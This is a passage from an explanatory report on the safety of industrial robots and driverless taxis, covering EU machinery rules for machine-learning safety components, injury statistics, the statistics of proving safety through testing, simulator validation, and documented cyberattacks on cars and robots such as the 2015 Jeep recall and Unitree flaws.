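The Regulation addresses updates by defining a "substantial modification". This is, broadly, a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures. Whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part of the machine it affects. An employer who reprograms a robot so that its arm swings outside its old area, and who then needs a new fence or scanner, could become the manufacturer without intending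 to.

Manufacturers of ordinary robot cells can still assess their own machines, prepare the technical file, sign the declaration and attach the CE mark. This makes the European system for robots closer to American self-certification of cars than to European type approval. If manufacturers follow a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the authorities presume the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that the EU listed the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive. A manufacturer selling a cell after 20 January 2027 will need to check that the listing also applies under the Regulation.

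An outside body must assess six categories of higher-risk machinery, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Most cover familiar machinery, such as vehicle lifts, but one covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another covers machines with such a system built in. A camera that keeps learning to recognise people, and stops the robot's arm when it detects someone, would need outside assessment, while a camera that learns to pick castings out of a bin would not, because that task is not a safety function.

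The rule is less clear about a model that learned from examples in the laboratory and does not change after sale, because its behaviour came from machine learning but is no longer evolving. A manufacturer has a commercial reason to argue that such a model is outside the category, since external assessment takes time and money. Zoox's taxis failed to recognise smoke, which suggests that a fixed model can be dangerous too. But a fixed model is easier to assess, because the version in the factory is the one the assessor tested.

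Under the original rules, a machinery safety component that used AI would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026, moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so most of that Act's requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, record keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, concludes that a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

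*Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, an article in Social Europe, calls the decision "so concerning" because AI is increasingly taking over the protective role of guards and human judgement. The decision does not by itself delay the rules, since the same law also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The danger is that the Commission may finish the detailed requirements the EU has promised late, or make them weaker. If they are late, other products on the AI Act's main list will have binding AI requirements and robots will not. Meanwhile, from January 2027, outside assessors will have to judge self-evolving safety components without those detailed requirements.

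### Deaths and injuries

The best count of deaths comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne searched the descriptions in a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots, and 32 occurred when a robot moving under its own power struck or crushed the worker.

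At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. Where the description gave the type of maintenance, it was usually clearing a jam, finding a fault or cleaning a sensor. The invented technician survived but is otherwise a fairly typical victim. A fence doesn't protect workers who have a reason to go inside it, as these did.

The total is uncertain. *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2017) reports that NIOSH had earlier counted 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. The two counts probably defined robots differently, since the census has no separate code for them. Layne also thinks he may have missed cases whose descriptions used other words. The number of deaths stayed roughly level, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while robots became much more common. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but the study does not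 measure it.

A newer study of injuries, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), draws on the records of Ohio's state workers' compensation insurer. Three reviewers independently read 2,399 possible cases and kept 1,076. These claims cost $8.3 million in total. Half of them cost $532 or less, but six claims for permanent total disability made up about half of the total cost. Because such serious claims are rare, a small employer could go many years without one and still know little about its risk.

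The study defines "robot-related" broadly. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting robot equipment or loading parts, and a tenth were for falls. The robot had no power in at least 202 cases. The study classes 76% of the claims as involving collaborative work, which is surprisingly high for a period that began before collaborative arms were common. The reviewers seem to have counted ordinary work with a robot, such as handling parts, as collaborative, so the figure is poor evidence that arms designed to work beside people are dangerous.

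Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and those for at least eight days off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, but they had no reliable count of workers or robots, so they could not calculate injury rates. Claims may have fallen because fewer people worked near robots at state-insured employers. The data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and probably include some of the heaviest users of robots.

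They also cite a study by Sanders and colleagues, which found 77 robot-related incidents in severe injury reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. None of these studies gives the share of injuries that software caused. The incident descriptions are often only a few sentences long, written by people who had no access to the controller. A report that the arm "started unexpectedly" could describe a programming error, a failed switch, or a colleague pressing the wrong button. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* adds that injuries involving newer kinds of robot are poorly documented. Suresh and colleagues recommend that injury reports include the robot's model number. Adding the software version would take almost no extra work and would let investigators check whether accidents in different factories had the same cause.

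### Mobile robots and humanoids

An integrator can't assess a mobile robot as if it will always work in one place with one layout. Its braking distance depends on its load and on whether the floor is wet, and a new shelf can block the scanner's view of an aisle. Mobile robots can also cause the same kinds of accidents as robots in fixed cells, but without a gate that workers can lock. Layne describes an automatic forklift that restarted and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it.

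ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and the US standard R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. An arm mounted on a mobile base may have to meet the standards for both the arm and the base, and someone still has to check what happens when the two move at the same time. A base that is stable on its own could tip over when the arm reaches out with a heavy part.

Robots that have to balance do not fit any of these documents well. BSI, the British standards body, says in its entry for a proposed new standard that ISO 3691-4 excludes machines that actively control their stability, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

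A humanoid can fall on somebody when it shuts down, so people's safety depends partly on its balance software, and a crash of that software is itself dangerous. The risk of a fall also changes the separation distance. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can topple onto someone 1.7 metres away, well outside the 1.09 metres in the example above, even if it had stopped walking in time.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is the committee draft of the missing standard, ISO 25785-1, and covers self-balancing machines whether they have legs, wheels or something else. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. If the work stays on schedule, the standard would be published around mid-2028. A parallel European project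 began in January 2026. The outline published by DIN, the German standards body, excludes extreme climates, explosive surroundings and dangerous loads such as molten metal, so a humanoid that ladles metal in a foundry would still have no standard of its own.

The draft also applies only to industrial sites, while IEEE notes that developers want humanoids to work in healthcare and with the public. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, a market analysis of the industry's safety meeting, predicts that users will bear the risk of injury and damage from falling robots until the standard is published. Sales contracts may assign the risk this way, but an employer cannot sign away an injured worker's rights against the maker. For now, a factory that buys a humanoid has to write its own risk assessment with little precedent, and its insurer will have no agreed requirements to check it against.

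## What testing can prove before a machine is put to use

Companies rely on tests whether they self-certify a vehicle, apply for approval or sign the declaration for a robot cell. A test without an accident proves less when accidents are rare to begin with. American drivers cover about 90 million miles for each road death, so a driverless taxi could complete a long test without killing anyone and still be several times more dangerous than a human driver.

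### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, and every mile carries the same risk. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *r*. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is that figure multiplied by itself *n* times, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. Setting this chance at 5% gives

*rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the fleet's death rate is about 3/*n* per mile, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A fleet with a higher rate would drive that far without a death less than one time in 20. People often misread the bound as a 95% chance that the fleet is safe.

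The rule applies to any repeated trial. In the hypothetical safety case, the taxi stopped in time in all 500 braking tests on a track. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3/500, so it could still fail as often as about once in 167 attempts.

The US road death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). A fleet would have to drive 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the RAND Corporation report usually cited for this argument, calculated 275 million miles from the 2013 rate of 1.09. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 lower, at 0.99, which would raise the requirement to about 303 million miles.

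Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google had 55 test cars at the time. A fleet of 4,000 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 272 million miles in about 16 months, but the taxis would be carrying passengers throughout that time, before the company had the evidence.

Less serious events are easier to test for because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. But that benchmark is less reliable because people do not report every injury. A robotaxi company that reports every minor injury could wrongly appear less safe than human drivers.

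### Deaths during the test, and proof of an improvement

If someone dies during the test, the requirement grows. The table applies the same statistics to the 2025 death rate.

| Deaths during the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 572 million |
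| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 956 million |

If a company plans a test of 272 million miles and a death occurs, it cannot extend the test to 431 million miles and claim the same confidence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that the extension gives an unsafe system a second chance to pass by luck. In this example, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass at one of the two stages about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Anyone relying on the result should therefore ask when the company set the test's length.

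Showing that the taxis are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the taxis' true death rate were 20% lower, the company would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence, and about 11 billion for an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles, because each halving of the difference roughly quadruples the distance. The fleet of 4,000 taxis would need more than 50 years to drive 11 billion miles, but it could show a 20% improvement in reported injuries after 161 million miles, or about ten months. An early claim of greater safety is therefore much more believable for injuries than for deaths.

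### Scenarios, tracks and near misses

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* examines ten ways to reduce the amount of road testing. It finds substantial shortcomings in all of them and concludes that none can fully replace driving on real roads. This conclusion is more convincing because Continental, the car parts supplier that funded the work, would benefit from shorter tests.

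Scenario testing concentrates on situations where accidents are likely. If a taxi turns right beside a cyclist once every 500 miles, it would have to drive 150 million miles to make 300,000 such turns, but a company can simulate them. If the simulated taxi never hits the cyclist, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 100,000 turns. At one turn every 500 miles, that is less than one such collision in 50 million miles. If the turn frequency and the failure rate each have 95% confidence, the result has at least 90%.

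Testing turns in simulation saves an enormous amount of driving, but it assumes the simulated turns have the same mix of speeds, distances, light and rain as real ones. Developers often choose scenarios to cover a list of possibilities instead of matching that mix. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) explains why such coverage does not measure risk. If engineers describe a turn by six properties and try ten values of each, they have a million combinations. The choice of ten values is arbitrary, and a taxi that passes at 20 and 25 mph might fail at 22. Even complete coverage doesn't show how often the taxi will meet the situations it handles badly, and there is no agreed rule for when to stop testing.

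Finding more faults doesn't always make a vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers who searched for unusual scenarios could fix many such faults and barely change the accident rate. Testing in ordinary driving is more likely to reveal the faults that passengers will encounter. In Zhao and colleagues' models, neither method is always better.

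Track tests depend on the assumption that a foam cyclist looks like a real one to the sensors, and that the engineers have picked the right situations to test.

Near misses happen more often than crashes, so engineers can measure them sooner. One method, extreme value analysis, uses the closest approaches in the data to estimate how often a collision would occur. It assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. That may be true of late braking, but a taxi that never detects a cyclist may hit the cyclist with no near misses beforehand.

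Engineers can estimate how often a vehicle will make needless emergency stops by multiplying how often its software wrongly predicts a collision by the share of those predictions that trigger braking. They could take that share from recordings from an older model, but only if they can show that the new software makes the same kinds of wrong prediction.

### Checking a simulator against real runs

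A simulator can mislead engineers in two ways, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. If it is easier than reality, it gives them false confidence in the software. If its faults make the software fail where a real car would succeed, they waste time on false alarms. Of the 235 studies reviewed, 94% reported some validation or measurement, but only 61 combined different kinds of measurement, such as the accuracy of the sensor readings and of the vehicle's movements. Combining them matters because a simulator can produce convincing camera images and still model braking incorrectly.

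The basic check on a simulator is to run the same software through the same events on the road and in simulation. In *Sim2Val* (2025), researchers selected junctions, bends and stops from real test drives. The simulator replayed two seconds of each recording and then let the software drive for eight. They compared measurements from the simulated runs, such as the final distance to the nearest road user, with those from the real drives. If the two sets of results rise and fall together, many simulated runs can make an estimate from a few real ones more precise. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes an experiment in which Daza and colleagues compared the steering angle, the sideways acceleration and the distance from the intended path.

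*Cam2Sim* (2026) reports a small validation of this kind. The driving software completed a route in all three real-world runs. In an ordinary simulator it failed all three times, after covering 20% to 23% of the route. These failures were false alarms, because the software completed all three simulated runs when it was given more realistic images from a neural reconstruction of the scene.

Three successful runs are weak evidence, though, because software that failed 63% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about one time in 20. The real car never failed, so the experiment also cannot show whether the improved simulator would reveal a real failure, which matters more for safety.

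A simulator can also be accurate on one measurement and inaccurate on another. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), a real car and a simulated one rotated by the same amount during a stunt turn, but in one comparison the simulated car peaked at 208 degrees a second and the real one at 40. The simulated car did most of its turning in about 1.3 seconds, while the real one turned almost evenly throughout. An engineer could use this simulator to predict the direction the car would finally face, but not when it would face that way. A few tenths of a second might determine whether a self-driving taxi hits a cyclist, so a developer using simulated right turns as evidence of safety would need to show that their timing matches that of real turns.

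### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics takes into account what a company knew before the test, which the rule of three doesn't use. An assessor states how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand and then updates those beliefs with the test results. The answer depends heavily on the starting beliefs, and a company could choose favourable ones.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits that freedom. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the taxis meet a certain safety goal, and assumes the worst about everything else. In the worst case, the taxis either only just meet the goal or only just miss the rate that the company wants to prove. If *θ* is the starting confidence, *p* the rate to be proved and *ε* the goal, the number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence is

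*n* = ln[19 × (1 − *θ*) / *θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to the 2013 death rate, with the goal that the taxis be 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the taxis meet this goal, 69 million miles are enough, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, 476 million miles are needed.

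The whole saving comes from the 90% confidence, so an opposing expert would challenge that first. The paper suggests that a company might justify such confidence with a back-up safety system that contains no machine learning and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. The argument is reasonable, but a belief that the taxis are 100 times safer than people needs strong evidence of its own.

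### After a software update

All these calculations assume that the software stays the same. But as Waymo's school bus recall showed, a change can have effects in situations nobody meant to alter. If the company with 4,000 taxis releases a new version every four weeks, each version drives about 15 million miles. Even without a death, the rule of three shows only that the rate for that version is below about 20 per 100 million miles, or 18 times the human rate.

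Most of the program usually stays the same between versions, so discarding all the earlier evidence would be wasteful. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* calculates how much of that evidence a company can reuse. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough to prove the claim. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did. It can need more because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety but knows only that the new one is probably no worse.

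A change in driving conditions also weakens old evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. They have not yet extended this version of their method to software updates.

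Companies use several kinds of checks to regain some of the lost confidence. One is regression testing, in which engineers run the new version through situations that earlier versions handled correctly and through recordings of past incidents. These tests can show that the new version has not broken something that used to work, but only in the situations tested.

In shadow running, the new software version receives live sensor data while the old one drives, and engineers study cases where their decisions differ. This exposes the new version to real traffic at almost no risk. But if the old version brakes for a cyclist and the new one would have continued, engineers can't observe how the cyclist would have reacted. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that tests on recorded data and tests where the software controls the car can find failures in different situations.

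In a staged release, a few taxis get the new version first. If 40 of the 4,000 taxis got it, they would drive about 2 million miles in a year. A fault that causes trouble every 10,000 miles would show up within days, and few people would be exposed to it. A fault that appears only once in 2 million miles would probably go unnoticed in a trial of a few weeks. The developer of the taxi that hit the cyclist had sent the update to every taxi at once, so it had no earlier road experience with the new version, and any fault would affect the whole fleet.

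### Testing a robot cell

An acceptance test checks a finished robot cell before production starts. The integrator creates the situation each safety function is meant for and watches the arm. Opening the gate and seeing the arm stop checks only half of the gate function, which must also prevent the kind of restart that broke the technician's shoulder. Checking the restart takes a few minutes and requires someone to leave the gate open, block and then clear the optical sensor from outside the fence, and see whether the arm moves before anyone presses the reset button.

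A robot cell is easier to test than a city street because engineers can list most of the conditions that matter in a cell, which nobody can do for a street. The gate is open or closed, the sensor is blocked or clear, the arm is in automatic or manual mode, and the reset button is pressed or not. These four conditions give 16 combinations and 240 possible changes from one combination to another, few enough for a tester to try them all.

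A company can also accept more frequent failures on a restricted site if each one does less harm. For a slow vehicle, it might accept one minor failure per 1,000 miles. The rule of three would require about 3,000 miles without a failure to support that rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives a figure below 1,000 miles if there is a strong belief before testing that the vehicle is safe enough.

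Long service in a factory can be misleading evidence of safety. A robot cell might load half a million castings in a year without hurting anyone, but if a technician enters once a month, people have been at risk only 12 times. The chance of an injury on each visit could still be as high as 22%.

Acceptance tests normally use a machine in working order, but in fault injection engineers create a fault on purpose. They might disconnect one of the gate's two safety channels and check that the other still stops the arm, or delay a message between two computers. They could also cut a taxi's mobile connection to see whether the taxi pulls over or stops in the middle of the road, as Baidu's taxis did in Wuhan. These tests show how a machine responds to a fault but not how often the fault will occur, and they cover only the faults that someone has thought of.

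The separation distance depends on how long the arm takes to stop. To measure this, engineers run the arm at full speed with its heaviest load, trigger a stop, record the time and distance, and repeat. They need the slowest result, not the average. Mechanical brakes vary fairly little, so 30 trial stops may be enough to check them. Software delays can be harder to catch. If a controller reacts late in one stop out of 50, 30 trials will miss the problem more than half the time, so engineers should also trigger stops when the controller is busiest.

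Learned control removes much of this advantage. If a model decides how the arm moves from camera images, engineers have to consider every possible image as well as the 16 combinations. A robot that handles a dull casting correctly may fail with a shiny one, and retraining can change both results. Simulation helps, but researchers often judge simulators by a standard that is too low for safety.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a paper on learned robot control, judges simulators mainly by whether they rank models in the same order as real tests and reveal the same weaknesses. A simulator that overstated every model's success rate by 20 percentage points could still rank the models correctly. Such a simulator would be good enough for choosing a model, but it would badly underestimate the number of failures.

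Integrators can avoid much of the problem by putting the learned model inside ordinary, thoroughly testable limits on the arm's speed, force and reach. This works for a fixed arm behind a fence, but not for a humanoid that might fall over when a limit stops it.

### What a test report must contain

Suppose the taxi developer answers the cyclist's claim with a report of 50,000 successful tests involving bicycles. Her expert would need the following information to judge whether the tests are relevant to her accident.

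| Information in the report | Why the cyclist's expert needs it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the software, maps, sensors and settings | The developer had changed the software the day before |
| Speeds, positions, light and weather in each test | Perhaps none of the tests resembled the right turn that injured her |
| How and when the developer chose the tests, their number and the pass mark | It may have stopped testing after a good run of results |
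| Every failed, abandoned or excluded test | The 50,000 may be only the successes |
| For simulated tests, a comparison with real runs | The simulated taxi may brake earlier than a real one |
| The original recordings and the rule for judging each result | Without them she cannot check the results or repeat a test |

The type of each error also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an invented example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions. It intervenes twice when there is no danger and twice fails to intervene when there is. If the log records only the total number of errors, an assessor cannot tell whether the monitor missed four dangers or none. Salako and Muhammad show that such incomplete data, even when used cautiously, can make software look safer than it is.

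It can also be hard to decide what counts as an error. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that someone then has to use data from before the braking to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and that the answer depends partly on the model used. The report should therefore identify which results were observed directly and which were reconstructed.

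Even if the report is complete, tests that closely match her accident and use the software version installed that day would be much better evidence than thousands of tests in other situations.

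## Hacking, security standards and who bears the loss

If a fleet of driverless taxis has covered 272 million miles without a death, that is good evidence about accidents but hardly any about hacking, since nobody may have attacked it during those miles. A failure rate from ordinary use measures how often dangerous conditions arise by chance, but an attacker looks for those conditions and creates them deliberately. Suppose a taxi fails to brake only when two unusual messages reach its computer together, which happens by chance once in a billion miles. Someone who can send both messages can cause the failure whenever a cyclist is in front of the taxi, and can do so in every taxi with the same software.

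Back-ups also offer less protection against an attacker than against random failures. Suppose the gate of a robot cell has two safety channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. But an attacker who can change the program that reads both channels can disable them in one step. Security engineers therefore ask how difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do, and rarely try to predict how often one will happen.

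### Ways into a vehicle or a robot

A driverless taxi connects to the mobile network through a computer called the telematics unit. An attacker who gets past this unit may be able to reach the brakes and steering if the vehicle maker has not separated them from it properly. A supplier's part can also contain a weakness. The update server is an especially attractive target because every taxi in the fleet accepts software from it. An attacker can also mislead a camera or a laser scanner from the roadside without access to the taxi's computers. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety and security, recommends comparing different kinds of sensor with one another and running a separate safety check before the machine moves.

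Attackers can reach a factory robot mainly through its controller, the network or the remote maintenance connection. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) explains that an industrial robot's parts communicate over an internal network, while a second network links the robot to the factory's systems and possibly to the internet. Remote maintenance lets an integrator repair a robot cell without travelling to it, but anyone who steals the integrator's login gets the same access, perhaps to several customers' cells.

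An attack on the controller is dangerous because it can change the arm's movement directly, regardless of the task program. *From bits to atoms* notes that worn parts, drifting settings and late commands can disturb the movement in the same way, so an investigator may struggle to tell an attack from a fault. The attacker's route also affects who gets sued. The claim is likely to fall on the ADS developer if the update server was weak, or on the integrator if a maintenance login was stolen.

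### The Jeep recall of 2015

On 21 July 2015, *Wired* magazine described how two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had used the mobile connection of a Jeep's radio to interfere remotely with its brakes, steering, throttle and ignition. Two days later the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, began a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles.

By July 2015, Fiat Chrysler's American business, FCA US, had known of a weakness for 18 months. According to its chronology for NHTSA (FCA US, 2015), an outside firm found the weakness during a security test in January 2014. A communications port had been left open by mistake and accepted commands from unknown senders. New cars began to receive a fix in July 2014, but owners of older cars waited until July 2015. The company first planned to offer the update as an ordinary service improvement. NHTSA asked for a safety recall, and the company agreed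 but denied that the weakness was a legal defect.

Sprint, the mobile network provider, blocked access to the port nationwide within days, without owners having to do anything. Updating the cars took much longer. The carmaker had updated 38% of them by its October 2015 report and 80% by July 2016, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) puts the figure at almost 99% two years after the recall began. A weakness that only owners or dealers could fix might therefore have remained open in hundreds of thousands of cars for a year after it became public.

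NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the agency's inquiry, lists 30 complaints or reports that might have involved hacking. Twenty-six of them arrived after the magazine article, and most concerned things like the radio or the air conditioning. The agency confirmed no hacking and found no crashes or injuries, but said that closing the inquiry did not rule out a safety defect. Owners also sued, claiming they had paid too much for vulnerable cars. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, *Flynn v. FCA US*, because they had not produced evidence of a loss.

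### Demonstrations on robots

*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) reports that researchers hacked a mobile robot that carries goods around factories. They changed the program of its safety controller, which cuts power to the motors when a laser scanner detects an obstacle. The robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them, and the researchers could disable the emergency stop in the same way. They got in because of poor basic security, such as unchanged default passwords. The manufacturer acknowledged the problem and fixed it. An integrator's reliability calculation for the scanner would have been correct but would not have revealed the danger.

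*Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) describes a prototype of ransomware, software that locks a machine until its owner pays. The prototype made a small collaborative arm from Universal Robots unusable. The paper warns that a more aggressive attacker could make an arm damage itself or hurt people, but the researchers did not test this. *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) reports simulated attacks on an installation running ROS, a widely used set of open-source robot software. The researchers achieved most of their goals and concluded that users could hardly guarantee security without extra protection. Both results are several years old, and manufacturers may have fixed these weaknesses since.

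An attack can cause harm without an obvious accident. *Security Landscape for Robotics* describes attacks that make a robot arm less accurate. If a welding robot is slightly inaccurate for a week, a bad weld may injure someone using the product months later, and an investigator would have little reason to suspect the robot.

In September 2025 researchers disclosed a weakness in the wireless set-up of several humanoid and four-legged robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected models. The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May. According to the timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), published by the security research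 group AHA!, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. After the disclosure Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes, but AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates did not fix this weakness.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that Unitree's G1 humanoid also sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling the operator, which is mainly a privacy problem. They nevertheless considered its security design the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. Mayoral-Vilches founded a company that sells robot security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), which is based on taking a G1 apart, describes a similar mixture of sophisticated protection and serious weaknesses. Security also differs greatly between manufacturers,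 so an insurer would learn little about the risk from knowing only that a robot has four legs. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) contrasts Unitree with Boston Dynamics, whose Spot robot many people in the field treat as the benchmark.

### Findings from 2026, and the lack of recorded injuries

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two new ways to take over a version of Unitree's G1 robot. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reports that nobody had verified a firmware fix by the day of publication. Unitree responded faster than it had in 2025. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the company had already corrected its cloud service in July and released new firmware on 1 September, though Laflamme had not checked whether the new firmware worked. He had tested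 the attack's spread from robot to robot on only two machines in one room.

Spain's cybersecurity agency published three weaknesses in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without a login. The agency reported no fix.

Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a new public database had recorded 255 weaknesses in robots by mid-November 2026, and that only half had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software. The group that runs the database judged that 81 of the robot weaknesses could seriously affect physical safety. The database covers only what researchers looked for and chose to publish, so these figures don't show how secure a typical factory robot is.

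None of these demonstrations injured anyone, and there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone being injured because an automated vehicle or industrial robot was hacked. This is somewhat reassuring, but injury reports rarely include enough detail about the software to reveal an attack. There is also still no full public explanation of why Baidu's taxis stopped in Wuhan. Insurers trying to price the risk of injury from hacking know of a growing number of weaknesses but have no past claims on which to base a price.

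### Rating a threat under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the car industry's standard for security engineering. Engineers list what an attacker could interfere with and describe the resulting harm. They rate its impact on safety, finances, the vehicle's operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. They work out how an attacker could cause that harm and rate how feasible the attack is. They combine the two ratings into a risk value, usually from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it.

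In one method from the standard's annexes, engineers assign points for each factor that makes an attack difficult. The table shows this method applied to a hypothetical weakness in the taxi's telematics unit that would let an attacker brake the taxi suddenly on a fast road. The impact is severe because people could die.

| What the attacker needs | To find the weakness unaided | After someone publishes the method |
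|---|---|---|
| Time | More than six months: 19 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Several experts: 8 | One proficient person: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the taxi | Unlimited, by mobile network: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **38** | **4** |
| Feasibility | Very low (25 points or more) | High (13 points or fewer) |
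| Risk value for a severe impact | 2 | 5 |

The risk rises from 2 to 5 even though the taxi has not changed. A company that rated the weakness only once, before launch, could reasonably have accepted it and then left thousands of taxis exposed. After an attack, a lawyer would ask when the company last revised the rating.

Small differences in engineers' estimates can also change the result considerably. An attack that takes up to a month gets 4 points for time, while one that takes slightly longer gets 17. Suppose an attack also needs one expert (6 points), restricted information (3) and specialised equipment (4). An estimate of four weeks gives a total of 17, medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. An estimate of five weeks raises the total to 30 and lowers the risk value to 2.

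AI may make such estimates go out of date sooner. The law firm Freshfields notes in *Product Risks Today* (2026) that AI helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses more quickly. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its models found 11 of 21 known bugs in existing software without hints. A rating that assumes the attacker needs several experts and six months should probably get an early review.

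### UN Regulations 155 and 156

WP.29, the UN vehicle forum, adopted two security regulations in 2020. They apply in countries that use UN type approval and have adopted them, and the EU has required both for all new cars since July 2024. The United States has no equivalent requirement, only voluntary guidance from NHTSA.

Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system before it can get approval for a vehicle type. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must assess the threats to each type, manage risks from suppliers, and monitor for attacks after sale, reporting the results to the authority at least once a year. It must also deal with serious weaknesses "within a reasonable timeframe", so a court would have to decide whether a delay of, for example, 18 months was too long. Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434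 to prepare the evidence, but the regulation doesn't require it.

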